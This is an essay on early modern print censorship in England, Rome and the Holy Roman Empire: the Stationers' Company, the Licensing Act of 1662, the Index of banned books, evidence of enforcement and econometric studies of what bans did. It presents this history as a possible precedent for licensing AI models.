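# Censorship and licensing of print as a precedent for governing AI

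## How early modern authorities controlled print

Between about 1520 and 1695, popes, emperors and the English state tried to govern a new technology, the printing press, by deciding who could use it and what they could print. People are discussing this history again because some propose licensing AI models, which would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a powerful model. Whether print licensing is a useful precedent depends first on what the old rules required.

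Early modern authorities had four instruments for controlling print, and most authorities used several together. Under pre-publication licensing, nobody could print a work until an official had read and approved it. Governments also controlled the trade by limiting who could own a press, how many presses there could be and where they could stand. The press served as a chokepoint, meaning a scarce thing that a regulator can watch or withhold, and watching a few dozen workshops takes far less labour than reading every manuscript. Lists of banned works named the books and authors that printers, booksellers and readers had to avoid. Courts could also punish authors and printers after publication with fines, imprisonment or execution, for example for seditious libel, which was printed criticism that the law treated as a crime against the state.

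### England: the charter of 1557

England gave much of the work of controlling print to a guild. London's scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers had formed the guild in 1403, and in 1557 Queen Mary I granted it a royal charter as the Stationers' Company. According to *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008), the charter's most important clause gave the Company a monopoly. Only its members, or people with a licence from the Crown, could print anything for sale in England. Other guilds had weaker control over their trades, because London custom generally let a member of one company practise the trade of another.

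The charter also gave the Company's master and two wardens powers that look more like those of police. As Allen prints it in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent* (1828), they could search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller "as often as they please". They could seize anything there that broke a statute or proclamation, and burn it or keep it for the Company's use.

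The Company then wrote its own rules. A member who wanted to print a work had to get a licence from the wardens and enter it in the Company's Register, and the entry gave that member the sole right to print it. Before the end of 1557, the Company had fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without a licence. The licence concerned property more than doctrine. In 1559, Queen Elizabeth I gave the separate task of approving books' contents to a church body, the High Commission.

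Historians disagree about what the Crown got in return. The preamble presents the charter as a remedy for "seditious and heretical books", so an older school, which Deazley illustrates from Harry Ransom, saw a straightforward bargain in which the stationers got their monopoly and policed the press for the Queen. Cyndia Clegg, John Feather and D. M. Loades read it as an ordinary grant to a trade that had asked for one. Two facts support their reading. The guild had already petitioned for a charter in 1542, under Henry VIII. And Elizabeth, a Protestant, confirmed Mary's charter in 1559 almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which would be strange if the charter had been designed to catch Protestants. The clauses that Allen prints fit a modest version of the bargain. They give the officers a power to search but no duty to use it, so the Crown secured a body of tradesmen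 with a commercial motive for hunting down illegal presses.

The Crown kept its own legal powers against books it considered dangerous. Deazley counts eleven statutes on treason and sedition under Elizabeth, and eleven royal proclamations against particular works. A 1581 law set the death penalty for writing or printing anything false and seditious that defamed the Queen or encouraged rebellion.

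### One manuscript under the Licensing Act of 1662

The Star Chamber, a royal court, tightened controls on printing by decree in 1566, 1586 and 1637. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, and civil war followed. When Charles II returned in 1660, he could still ban particular books and have their printers arrested, but *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) notes that these methods did not amount to a general check before publication. The Licensing Act introduced one, mostly by giving the rules of the 1637 decree the force of statute. Its preamble stated that there were "no surer meanes" of prevention than reducing the number of presses.

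Suppose a London bookseller in 1663 buys the manuscript of an English-language history of the civil war and wants to publish it lawfully. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* sets out how to do so.

England's Licensing Act of 1662 divided licensing by subject. Books on the common law went to the Lord Chancellor or the senior judges, books on heraldry to the Earl Marshal, and histories of the realm to the Secretaries of State. Divinity, medicine, philosophy and the other arts and sciences went to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, though the chancellors of Oxford and Cambridge could license books for printing within their own universities. All of these licensers except the university chancellors could appoint others to read for them. In August 1663 the king also made Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, Surveyor of the Press. Deazley reports that the post allowed him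 to license books outside the main subjects.

The licenser had to see the whole book, including the title, preface, dedication and tables. For a book in English, he could demand two handwritten copies. He returned one to the owner for printing and kept the other, so that nobody could alter the text without his knowledge. If he approved, he signed a statement that the book held nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the Church of England, the state, or "good life or good manners". The printer had to print this licence, with the licenser's name, at the front of the book.

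The book also had to be entered in the Stationers' Register before it could lawfully be printed. Entry served as a title of ownership too. Anyone who printed or imported the work without the owner's consent forfeited the copies and owed a further six shillings and eightpence for each, half to the king and half to the owner if the owner sued in time. Booksellers therefore had their own reason to cooperate with censorship.

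The Act required the number of master printers to fall, by death or otherwise, to twenty and stay there, not counting the king's printers and those of the universities. *Cum privilegio* (Nipps, 2014) describes this as a cap of twenty London printing offices. The clause does not mention London, but the only provincial presses the Act expressly allowed were those of the universities and of York. Most of the twenty printers could keep two presses, and a past master or upper warden of the Company could keep three, which allowed a little over forty presses in total. The Archbishop and the Bishop of London filled vacancies. Each printer gave a bond of £300, with guarantors, not to print anything unlicensed.

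Controls also applied to the people who supplied printers with equipment and premises. Only four master founders could cast type. Carpenters who built presses, smiths who forged the ironwork, merchants who imported type and landlords who let rooms for printing first had to tell the Company who the customer was. Those who failed to give notice were fined £5, half of which went to whoever sued. Parliament also blamed unemployed journeymen for much "secret Printing in corners", so it required master printers without a journeyman to take on any who applied.

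The bookseller could now print the book. It had to carry the printer's name, and the author's if the licenser asked for it. Three copies went to the Company for the king's library and the two universities.

A bookseller whom the Secretary of State had refused a licence could not legally have an English book printed in Amsterdam and shipped back. The Act banned the import of any book wholly or mostly in English, whether or not it had been printed in England before. Books in other languages could enter only through the port of London, unless the Archbishop or the Bishop gave special leave. The importer had to give the Archbishop or the Bishop a catalogue, and nobody could open the bales until a scholar of their choosing and a member of the Stationers' Company were present to inspect them. A customs officer who let a package through unexamined could lose his post. As an exception, qualified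 booksellers could import bound books that were at least ten years old and had not previously been prohibited.

Suppose instead that the bookseller had the history printed secretly in London. Royal messengers with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State could search any house or shop where they had probable reason to suspect printing. The Company's master and wardens could do the same with a constable and no warrant. Searching the home of a peer, or of anyone outside the book trades, required a special warrant from the king or a Secretary of State. An earlier bill had failed in 1661 because the Commons would not exempt the peers. Searchers could demand to see the licence and, if there was none, seize the sheets and the people. A justice of the peace then had to jail the offenders until trial. A first conviction barred a printer from the trade for three years, and a second barred him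 for life. The judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment "not extending to Life or Limb".

One clause of the Licensing Act of 1662 exempted a single stationer, John Streater, by name. Parliament first enacted the Act for two years and then renewed it, with a gap from 1679 to 1685, until it lapsed for good in 1695.

### Rome: the Index

In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required prior approval for printing in four German church provinces. Rome later became known for its index, a list of banned books, but universities had issued such lists first. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2018) dates the first formal index to the University of Paris in 1544, and the University of Louvain followed in 1546 on the instructions of the emperor Charles V.

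Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. According to Kawohl's *Commentary on the Imperial Privilege for Rösslin's Rose Garden*, its three parts listed authors whose works were all banned, specific forbidden works, and anonymous works by title. Annexes listed forbidden Bibles and 61 printers, most of them in Protestant towns. Everything these printers produced was banned, whatever its subject.

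The Index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. Becker and colleagues, following the historian J. M. De Bujanda, report that more than half of them contained nothing against religion. These were listed because their authors had left the Catholic faith, so even a herbal could be condemned if a Lutheran had written it.

Printers, booksellers and many scholars thought the list too severe. The Council of Trent, the assembly of bishops then reforming the Church, began revising it but could not agree on a text, and a papal commission finished the revision in 1564. The main new feature was ten general rules on how to control printing and what kinds of ideas to ban. With these rules, officials could judge new books that the list's compilers had never seen.

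Authorities could also ban an author's entire output or suspend a book "until corrected". To enforce a total ban, an official needed only the name on the title page. A suspended book stayed off limits until it was expurgated, meaning that particular passages were deleted or rewritten so that people could still own and read the rest. This was much more work for the censor, who had to go through the text and specify each change. The idea was older than the Index. In the English version of the Edict of Worms on Famous Trials, Charles V recalls offering Martin Luther in 1521 that, if he recanted, the authorities would keep whatever was good in his books and expurgate only what contradicted Church doctrine.

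Rome held that the Index bound all Catholics without any ruler's consent. Many rulers did not accept this, and the list's legal force came to depend on whether the local ruler had adopted it. Rulers adopted it by edict in Portugal, Bavaria and what is now Belgium. France did not adopt it, with some exceptions. Spain took over the Index's ten rules but never treated a Roman list as binding, because the Spanish Inquisition controlled censorship there and issued its own indexes. The Spanish crown had required permits for printing and importing books since 1502, long before the first Roman Index.

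### The Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire was made up of kingdoms, duchies and self-governing cities across central Europe, and no single administration covered all of it. Its laws on print were therefore mostly orders from the emperor and the Diet (the assembly of princes and cities) to the governments of these territories.

In the Edict of Worms of May 1521, Charles V outlawed Luther and forbade anyone to print, buy or sell his books, including any he had yet to write. Offenders risked a charge of high treason and the loss of their property, half of which would go to their accusers. Beyond Luther's own books, a clause that History of Information reproduces in English barred printers from publishing anything that touched on Scripture or its interpretation without the consent of the city clerk and a university's theology faculty. Kawohl's *Commentary on Imperial privileges for Conrad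 Celtis (1501/02)* dates prior censorship as a general rule in the Empire to this edict.

Kawohl traces how later Diets assigned this work. In 1524 the Diet of Nuremberg charged princes and other local authorities with supervising the printers in their lands. In 1529 the Diet of Speyer required local authorities to appoint a learned person to examine every text before printing. In 1530 the Diet of Augsburg made local authorities liable if they neglected this. That Diet's closing resolution, as translated in GHDI's *The Reformation Defined*, also ordered the Elector of Saxony and his Protestant allies to stop the printing and sale of anything new about the faith until the following April. From 1530 printers also had to put their name and place of work on the title page, according to a German history at Onleihe (2022).

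An imperial statute of 1548 confirmed the earlier rules. In 1570 the Diet banned presses from the countryside and allowed them only in Imperial Free Cities, university towns and towns where a prince resided, all of which had an authority close at hand. A statute of 1577 let imperial officials step in where local ones were too lax. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, city councils typically wrote the detailed rules for printers in the Free Cities.

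The emperor controlled print most directly at the Frankfurt book fair. In 1569 the Archbishop of Mainz chose a book commissar to act there on the emperor's behalf, and from 1597 this was a regular, year-round post. According to Kawohl's *Commentary on an Imperial privilege for Arnolt Schlick (1511)*, publishers had to give the commissar a complete list of everything they meant to sell, along with copies, before they could open their stands, and the copies then went on to the imperial court council in Vienna. Emperor Rudolf II repeated the demand for catalogues in a mandate of 1608.

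The emperor also granted privileges, which temporarily protected publishers against reprinting, but until 1760 a publisher could get one without a censor's approval. In England, by contrast, the Licensing Act required both a licence and an entry in the Register before a work could be lawfully printed.

| Regime | What it controlled | Who decided | Who enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, charter of 1557 | Who could print; who owned each title | The Crown granted the monopoly; the Company's wardens licensed titles | The Company's master and wardens |
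| England, Act of 1662 | Texts, printers, presses, type, imports and bookselling | Licensers for each subject; the Archbishop of Canterbury and Bishop of London chose the printers | Royal messengers, the Company's officers with a constable, justices of the peace |
| Rome, Indexes of 1559 and 1564 | Authors, titles and printers; from 1564 also kinds of writing | The pope and a papal commission | Bishops and inquisitors, and rulers who adopted the list |
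| Holy Roman Empire, from 1521 | Texts, printers' names, places for presses, books at the Frankfurt fair | The emperor and the Diet made the rules; local appointees read the texts | Princes and city councils; the book commissar at Frankfurt |

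## What archives and surviving books show about enforcement

Rome suspended many books "until corrected" without announcing the corrections. *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (Gingerich, 1981) reports that it made one exception. The Congregation of the Index, the body of cardinals in charge of the list of banned books, published exact changes to the 1543 treatise in which Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth moves around the Sun. Surviving copies therefore show whether their owners made the changes.

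### Rome: correcting Copernicus

The Congregation suspended Copernicus's book in March 1616, when hundreds of copies had long been in libraries across Europe. According to an internal report, probably by Cardinal Bonifacio Caetani, the cardinals wanted to save the book because the Church needed astronomy for its calendar. Cutting out the moving Earth would have destroyed the whole system, so Caetani proposed turning Copernicus's statements of fact into hypotheses. In 1620 the Congregation announced about a dozen changes along these lines. For example, a chapter on the "demonstration" of the Earth's threefold motion became one on the "hypothesis" of it.

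Gingerich, an astronomer at Harvard, spent a decade examining nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus*. Of about 400 copies in Europe, 33 (one in twelve) had the corrections Rome ordered in 1620. He used the copies' provenance to work out where most of them were that year. About 60% of the copies then in Italy were censored, but relatively few elsewhere were. Jesuit libraries in France held many copies and left most of them uncensored.

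He found no censored copies in Spain or Portugal. One uncensored copy in Madrid had belonged to Juan de Pineda, the theologian who edited the Spanish index. Pineda had cut out a short work by Copernicus's pupil Rheticus, which the 1566 edition reprinted and the Spanish index banned. He left Copernicus's own text alone because the Spanish index, the list that had force where he lived, specified no changes to it.

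Even in Italy, some owners complied only nominally. Others covered the condemned passages completely with ink or pasted paper, but the deletions in Galileo's own copy hardly hide anything.

Gingerich concludes that the suspension "probably merely gave Copernicus' ideas abundant free publicity". His evidence is thin. When Rome put a book by the astronomer Johannes Kepler on the Index in 1619, a Venetian correspondent assured Kepler that Italians would read it all the more attentively, but one might say that to any banned author. English prices are better evidence. Robertson (2009), in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, quotes a Kent gentleman who could have bought Sir Edward Dering's speeches for 14 pence one evening in 1642. After the Commons ordered the book burned, he could not get it for a crown (60 pence). In 1668 the diarist Samuel Pepys found that Thomas Hobbes's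 *Leviathan*, once 8 shillings, cost 24 second-hand because the bishops would not allow a reprint. Bans evidently made people want these books. But high prices also reflect scarcity, and they kept the books from readers who could not afford them.

The count of surviving copies may understate how far Italians complied, because the 400 don't include copies that owners burned or inquisitors confiscated. Copernicus's book was also large, expensive and technical, so people had more reason to keep it than a pamphlet. The margins of one book also can't show what other astronomers decided not to write. Gingerich thinks that Galileo's trial, a dozen years after the corrections, did far more damage than the censorship of Copernicus, and that it destroyed creative science in Italy for several generations.

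### The Empire: over the border from Leipzig

In the Holy Roman Empire, a printer who faced a strict ruler could move to the territory of a lenient one. Leipzig is a well-documented case. Duke George of Saxony, a determined Catholic, ruled the city, while the other branch of his family, which supported Luther, ruled the lands across a nearby border.

Until 1521 Leipzig printed more of Luther's works than any town except Wittenberg, where Luther lived. Then Duke George of Saxony enforced the Edict of Worms, as few other princes did. Claus (1987), in *Das Leipziger Druckschaffen der Jahre 1518-1539*, a catalogue of the city's printing, finds that the printing of Luther there practically stopped during 1521 and did not recover until the Peasants' War of the mid-1520s. The printers suffered badly because their traditional stock no longer sold well and the law kept them out of the market for the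 pamphlets readers wanted.

Some Leipzig printers moved work over the border. In 1522 a press opened in nearby Grimma, probably at the urging of the Leipzig printer Valentin Schumann. Claus lists twelve titles from Grimma, including three works by Luther and a German New Testament. In 1523 another Leipzig printer, Wolfgang Stöckel, opened a branch in Eilenburg. It printed Thomas Müntzer, a revolutionary preacher far more radical than Luther, so George's ban on Luther had helped Müntzer get into print. In 1524 Stöckel's equipment probably went on to Allstedt to supply Müntzer's own press.

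These were small workshops that lasted a year or two, while Leipzig produced about 1,600 editions between 1518 and 1539. George could also frighten the printers who stayed. In May 1527 he had Hans Hergot, a printer from Nuremberg, beheaded in Leipzig's market square for distributing a revolutionary tract. The tract's printer, Michael Blum, escaped. Lutheran printing in the city then died down for a decade, and Catholic authors from many places had their books printed there instead. The printers took this work only for a fee, since they would not risk their own money on books that few people wanted. When George died in 1539 and his Lutheran brother succeeded him, they had to change sides immediately. George had controlled what Leipzig printed for eighteen years, but he could not control what people wanted to read or what they could buy from nearby towns.

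### England: licences, the Register and the seizures

England had one government and, for most purposes, one printing town, so its rulers should have found enforcement easier. How well they did depends partly on what the Licensing Act was for. *The stationers and the printing acts* (Treadwell, 2002) describes the Act as a confused law that combined its two main sponsors' different aims with the wishes of those who had lobbied the committee.

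The Act failed if its aim was for an official to approve every text. The historian D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 items then known to survive from 1668. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) reports that only 52 of them, about 11%, had any form of the required licence. Even in royalist Oxford, the share was below half. The licensers were unpaid and often did not read submissions to the end. One of them, Edmund Bohun, complained of having to read "six or eight hours in a day" to keep up.

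The 11% figure measures how many printers followed the rule to print the licence at the front. A larger share of books had a censor's approval, because many licensed books were printed without the notice. Nobody can now work out the true share, and the Stationers' Register is no better as a guide. Robertson calls it radically incomplete because booksellers skipped entry to save the fourpenny fee, books printed by royal patent or at the universities did not need to be entered, and someone apparently tore out several leaves in the early 1690s. In 1676 alone, at least 148 books missing from the Register carried genuine licences.

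The government seems not to have minded unlicensed printing much. Robertson cites Treadwell's finding that, while the Act was in force, officials apparently brought no charges over works that were merely unlicensed. They prosecuted when they also thought a work seditious. The lack of a licence was easier to prove than sedition, which had to be argued, so the licensing rule gave officials a convenient charge that they could use selectively, and did, against almost anyone in the trade.

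In the main official records for 1641 to 1700, McKenzie found about 400 works that the authorities treated as suspect. He put this at 0.4% of everything printed and concluded that fear of the courts had almost no effect on the trade. Robertson searched more widely, in trial reports, county sessions rolls and royal proclamations, and counted each edition separately. He found at least 2,500 suspect titles and editions, against about 90,600 surviving titles, or roughly 2.75%. Robertson's count is better, because the total output McKenzie used for his percentage also counted editions separately. Even the higher figure is small, which may mean either that the censors were lax or that authors had learned what to avoid. Sir Henry Wotton ended a letter in 1639 by remarking that he lodged so near the Star Chamber "that my pen shakes in my hand". Some censorship also left no trace in the official records,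 as when Charles II kept Hobbes's history of the civil war, *Behemoth*, out of print for years.

Enforcement against selected targets could be severe. In 1664 Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, reported that he and his deputies had recently seized more than 31,000 pamphlets from dissenting booksellers. By 1670 he claimed to have suppressed over 600 different titles. He had reason to exaggerate, but Robertson points out that even half that many would be a lot for one office in seven years.

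L'Estrange's main complaint was about the Stationers' Company, which was supposed to help him. Its members knew where the illegal presses were, but they also profited from them and could warn one another of searches. Samuel Mearne, a warden of the Company, had agents take 1,500 copies of *A Treatise of Baptism* from the nonconformist bookseller Francis Smith. Mearne appears to have kept some. Two of his associates then reprinted the book under Smith's name, so that Smith would take the blame if the authorities noticed.

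### When control failed: 1641, 1679 and 1695

Press controls collapsed or lapsed three times in seventeenth-century England. Output rose each time, but each time something else was happening as well.

Robertson notes that the press had become unmanageable by the end of 1640, when the quarrel between king and Parliament was already creating demand for pamphlets. The abolition of the Star Chamber the next year added to a boom that had already begun. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643 and took more measures against unlicensed printing in that decade than England saw in any other period, but it was fighting a war and had few resources to spare for enforcement. It had more success against individual books. After the execution of Charles I in 1649, English printers produced 38 editions of *Eikon Basilike*, a book of meditations published in the king's name. Between 1650 and 1660 there were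 only four in Britain. Robertson credits the government for the fall, though some of it must reflect fading novelty.

The lapse of 1679 is more informative because the politics changed while the law was not in force. The Licensing Act expired in June 1679, during a panic over an invented Catholic plot to murder Charles II. The Whigs, who wanted to bar the king's Catholic brother James from the throne, relied on the press to win support and did not want to renew the Act. By March 1681 there were 23 periodicals, many of them hostile to James. Kazan reports that only four were left by August 1684, one of them L'Estrange's *Observator*. Charles had silenced most of the opposition press through proclamations, trials and propaganda before the Act was revived.

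Robertson compares the average number of titles British presses produced each year before and after the Act lapsed in 1695, leaving out periodicals. The average was 992 between 1662 and 1679, 1,536 between 1691 and 1694, and 1,896 between 1695 and 1700. He takes the overall rise as a sign of how far the Act had held the trade back, though more than half of it came before the lapse. He attributes much of that earlier increase to the revolution of 1688–89, which replaced James II with William III and Mary II. The average rose a further 23% after the lapse.

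Newspapers changed more abruptly. At the start of 1695 the official *London Gazette* was the only one. By the end of the year it had three rivals, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week.

Figures for the number of printers in 1695 range from 20 to about 50. The figure of 20 printing houses matches the Act's limit on master printers, so it probably comes from the law and not from a count of workshops. Treadwell, as Robertson quotes him, counted about 45 printing houses in London in 1695 and close to 70 ten years later. Kazan gives 50 printing presses in London in 1695 and 150 by 1705. A house could own several presses, so Kazan's figures should be well above Treadwell's. The 1705 figure is, but the 1695 figure is only slightly higher, which suggests that it may be a count of houses.

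If Treadwell is right, London had more than twice as many printing houses as the Act allowed. The limit on where printers could work held much better. Kazan finds that nobody built a press in England outside London, York and the two university towns while the Act was in force. A printer was at work in Bristol in the month the Act expired, and presses followed in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698. A new press was presumably much easier to notice in a town that had never had one than in London.

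### Why the Commons let the Act lapse

In February 1695 the Commons dropped the Licensing Act from a list of expiring laws due for renewal, but the Lords put it back. On 17 April the Commons agreed on eighteen reasons for refusing to renew it, and the next day the Lords gave way. The Act expired on 3 May.

The list begins with the complaint that the law "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". The Commons was making a narrow legal point, not declaring that censorship had failed. The Act was supposed to prevent seditious and treasonable books, yet it set no penalty for them and left offenders to the common law, which could punish them anyway. Its heavy penalties were for matters that concerned neither Church nor state.

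About twelve of the other reasons concern trade and property. The Company had a monopoly on most of the classical authors, so scholars paid "extravagant" prices for bad editions. Printers who had finished their apprenticeships could not set up in business. Customs officers had to leave packets of books unopened for the inspectors, but they could not know which packets held books without opening them.

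The Commons gave three reasons of a different kind near the end. It objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and observed that if James II had kept his throne, the word would have covered books against Catholicism. It also objected to searches of people's houses by day or night and to the judges' wide choice of punishments.

Much of this came from the philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke, a member of parliament, presented the Commons' reasons. Locke had written a memorandum against the Act a few months earlier. More than half of it attacks the Company's monopoly on ancient authors, and Deazley quotes his proposal to limit property in a book to 50 or 70 years after its first printing or its author's death. But Locke's first objection is that words like "heretical" and "offensive" are vague. He warned that a licenser might find the motion of the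 Earth heretical. He wanted everyone to have the "liberty to print whatever he would speak", and to answer to the law afterwards, as they did for speech.

John Milton had made a much broader case against licensing half a century earlier in *Areopagitica* (1644), which attacked Parliament's licensing order of 1643. He argued that licensing was an invention of the Catholic Inquisition, that God had given people reason so that they could judge books for themselves, and that ignorant licensers would deprive the public of good books. He believed truth would defeat falsehood in an open contest. He also thought licensing futile, since a state that wanted to improve manners by controlling books would have to control every other pastime too. He proposed instead that books carry the names of their author and printer, or at least of the printer, so that the courts could punish harmful books after publication.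 His tolerance did not extend to Catholics, and he later worked as a licenser himself.

Parliament ignored Milton in 1644, but later opponents of licensing borrowed from him for decades. One 1693 pamphlet, signed "J. M.", adapted *Areopagitica*. Milton's claim that licensing does nothing "to the end for which it was fram'd" is very close to the Commons' opening complaint.

Deazley thinks the Commons' motives in 1695 were commercial, and quotes the historian J. P. Kenyon's judgement that the Company's grip on the trade persuaded the Commons, "rather than any abstract love of freedom". The nineteenth-century historian Macaulay had complained that the Commons said nothing about whether unlicensed printing was a good thing. The eighteen reasons mostly support the commercial explanation. Kazan replies that the commercial and political complaints cannot be separated, because the Act controlled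 ideas through the monopoly and the limits on printers. L'Estrange had recommended restricting the number of presses for that purpose.

Kazan is right about how the Act worked, but that does not establish what members of parliament wanted. The bill that Clarke introduced in March 1695 to replace the Act is a better clue. It contained no compulsory licensing, and Clarke and a friend assured Locke that it gave "absolute Liberty" to print anything lawful to speak. At least one influential group wanted to end licensing as well as the monopoly. Most members probably had more practical worries. In 1693 Bohun, a Tory, had licensed a pamphlet which argued that William and Mary ruled by conquest. Both Houses condemned it and had him dismissed. His Whig predecessor had lost the post after licensing a book that outraged the Tories. With elections now due at least every three years, neither party could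 be sure which of them would control licensing.

Kazan's own explanation is mainly that, after the revolution, Parliament distrusted monopolies granted by the Crown, and the government needed an informed public to lend to it through new institutions such as the Bank of England, founded in 1694. The point about monopolies is convincing, since in their second reason the Commons questioned the Crown's right to grant them. The point about credit is weaker, because the newspapers Kazan cites were already explaining the Bank and the state lottery to investors in 1694, while the Licensing Act was still in force.

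Bohun, who supported licensing, argued that a seditious paper would already "have done a great part of the Mischief intended" by the time a court could punish it. Milton's scheme could not meet this objection, but the Commons still relied on the common law.

### What replaced licensing

When licensing ended in 1695, nobody could be sure it was gone for good. Kazan counts nine bills on the press between then and 1710, none of which passed the Commons. The government still used the criminal law against authors and printers. Under the law of seditious libel, an author could go to prison for a true statement. Lord Chief Justice Holt maintained in 1704 that no government could survive unless people were held to account for giving the public a bad opinion of it. The penalty for treason was death, and in 1693 the Crown had executed the printer William Anderton for two pamphlets that supported James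 II.

After losing its protection, the Stationers' Company lobbied Parliament for a new law, which resulted in the copyright statute of 1710. Deazley calls the Licensing Act the last time English law formally tied censorship to the Company's economic interests. After 1710, a bookseller could defend a title without involving a censor. In 1712, Parliament put a stamp duty on newspapers and pamphlets, which raised their prices regardless of content.

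Barber (2022), in *The Restraint of the Press in England, 1660-1715*, argues that in 1695 England moved from censorship before publication to restraint after it, rather than from control to freedom. The authorities went on harassing authors, printers and booksellers, who responded by censoring themselves, and in calmer times the government and the trade cooperated in policing the press. Black (2024), reviewing the book, welcomes its challenge to a simple story of liberation but thinks Barber may overstate the case and underplay political events. Black also notes that attempts to revive licensing failed in 1697, 1698, 1702, 1704 and 1712.

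Barber argues persuasively that control continued, since Anderton's execution and Holt's doctrine would have frightened any printer. But printers were much freer under the new controls than under the old ones. In the decade after the Act lapsed, London gained about 25 printing houses and a competitive newspaper press, and a printer in Exeter or Bristol could publish a pamphlet before any official had seen it.

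## What statistical studies find about the effects of censorship

England's Licensing Act covered the whole book trade, so historians cannot easily tell whether output rose after 1695 because the Act had lapsed or because of the politics of those years. The Catholic indexes are a better test because they banned only some authors.

Economists have studied bans with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change for banned authors with the change for other authors over the same years. Suppose that after a ban, the banned authors' chance of appearing in print in a given city falls by 2.5 percentage points, while other authors' chance falls by one point, perhaps because of a war. Economists using this method assume that the banned authors would have lost that one point anyway, and attribute the other 1.5 points to the ban. That estimate is right only if the two groups' chances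 would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups' chances moved together before the ban.

### Banned authors under nine indexes

Becker and colleagues, whose latest draft dates from February 2023, matched the indexes to a catalogue of 709,986 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. Authors who appear on an index wrote 13.5% of those editions. For each of nine indexes, Becker and colleagues took the cities within 500 km of where it was issued. They recorded whether each author appeared in print in each city in each of the three decades before the ban and the three after. They left out authors with fewer than 25 editions. They counted authors as banned even if an index listed only one of their works, because matching individual titles was impractical.

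Before the Paris index of 1544 appeared, the authors it listed had a 6.6% chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards their chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, a drop of 23% from the earlier level. The margin of error is wide, from about 5% to about 40%.

The draft's introduction gives a much larger fall, of more than two-thirds, in the number of books by forbidden authors. This figure probably comes from the 2021 version by Becker and colleagues, which divides the same 0.015 by a starting value of 0.023 to get 65%. The text calls 0.023 a number of editions, but the results list it as a chance of appearing in print. The 2023 draft raised the starting value to 0.066 without changing the claim in the introduction. When the economists counted editions, they found a fall of about 32% for Paris, but that estimate is statistically weaker than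 the 23%.

The table gives the results for all nine indexes. The significance level in the last column is the probability of a gap at least this large if the ban had no effect. "None" means a probability above 10%.

| Index | Chance of appearing in print before the ban | Change relative to other authors | Proportional fall | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 6.6% | −1.5 points | 23% | 1% |
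| Louvain, 1546 | 6.3% | −1.3 points | 21% | 5% |
| Portugal, 1547 | 0.9% | −0.3 points | 33% | None |
| Venice, 1549 | 5.7% | −1.4 points | 25% | 1% |
| Spain, 1551 | 0.8% | −0.2 points | 25% | 5% |
| Rome, 1559 | 1.5% | −0.5 points | 33% | 10% |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 4.1% | −0.4 points | 10% | None |
| Parma, 1580 | 2.6% | −0.6 points | 23% | 1% |
| Munich, 1582 | 3.8% | −0.3 points | 8% | None |

The Roman result is weak. It loses statistical significance when the comparison covers only ten years on either side of the ban, and the number of editions does not fall significantly over any period. The estimated fall for Portugal is as large as Rome's but is not significant, so the result does not rule out an effect. Writers on the Portuguese list were rarely printed nearby even before the ban, which left little room for a decline. Much of the area within 500 km of Lisbon is in Spain, where the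 Inquisition had operated since 1478.

These nine tests are not independent. Paris and Louvain are only about 300 km apart, so the two samples share many cities, and many names appear on more than one list.

Bans generally had larger effects inside the state that issued them. The fall was about 69% inside the index's own jurisdiction and 15% outside it for Louvain, 94% and 20% for Venice, and 32% and 20% for Paris. Becker and colleagues conclude that indexes worked only in their own jurisdictions, but the falls outside are also statistically significant for Paris and Venice. Printers abroad may have complied out of piety. The Paris index had a larger effect in cities surrounded by many places named after saints, which the economists use as a rough measure of religious feeling. Neighbouring states also had their own bans.

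Another possibility is that these authors were going out of fashion anyway. Censors tend to notice people at the height of their notoriety, when their popularity has the most room to decline. Becker and colleagues adjusted for how long each author had been in print, but this only reduced the Paris estimate from 1.5 points to 1.3. Trends for banned and other authors were also roughly parallel before every ban except Parma's. But in their 2021 version, the share of editions by authors on the indexes also declined after about 1550 in the Empire's Protestant cities. Protestant governments had no reason to enforce a Catholic list, so some of the decline probably had nothing to do with censorship.

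The Venetian index of 1549 raises the same doubt. It appears to have reduced printing of the authors it named by about 14% in its first ten years, even though the government never enforced it.

### Publishers in Venice

Becker and colleagues also looked at printers who had produced books that were about to be banned. After most of the bans, these printers became 30% to 50% less likely to print anything. This comparison is weaker because these printers were all in business before the ban, while the comparison group could include firms that opened later. Older firms were more likely to close in any case.

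*Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) mostly avoids this problem by following 27 family firms in Venice that published both before 1540 and after 1575. Until 1547, Venice resisted Roman pressure to censor its press. That year Henry VIII of England died and the emperor, Charles V, defeated the league of Protestant princes. Venice now needed the pope and the emperor as allies, so it set up a court for heresy. Publishers successfully opposed the city's own lists of banned books in 1549 and 1554, but Venice enforced the Roman Index of 1559.

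Between 1520 and 1547, 18 of the 27 firms published at least one book that a later index banned. Comino and colleagues treat these firms as exposed to censorship and compare them with the other nine. The two groups' output moved in parallel until 1559, which suggests that the unenforced lists had little effect on the firms' total output. This result doesn't rule out the fall that Becker and colleagues found for 1549, because a publisher could drop a few dangerous authors and print others instead.

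After 1559 the exposed firms' output fell by 6.6 editions a year relative to that of the other firms. To express this as a percentage, Comino and colleagues assume that the exposed firms would otherwise have kept their earlier lead of 4.5 editions a year. The other firms published about nine editions a year after 1559, so the exposed firms would have published about 13.5, and a drop of 6.6 from that is 49%.

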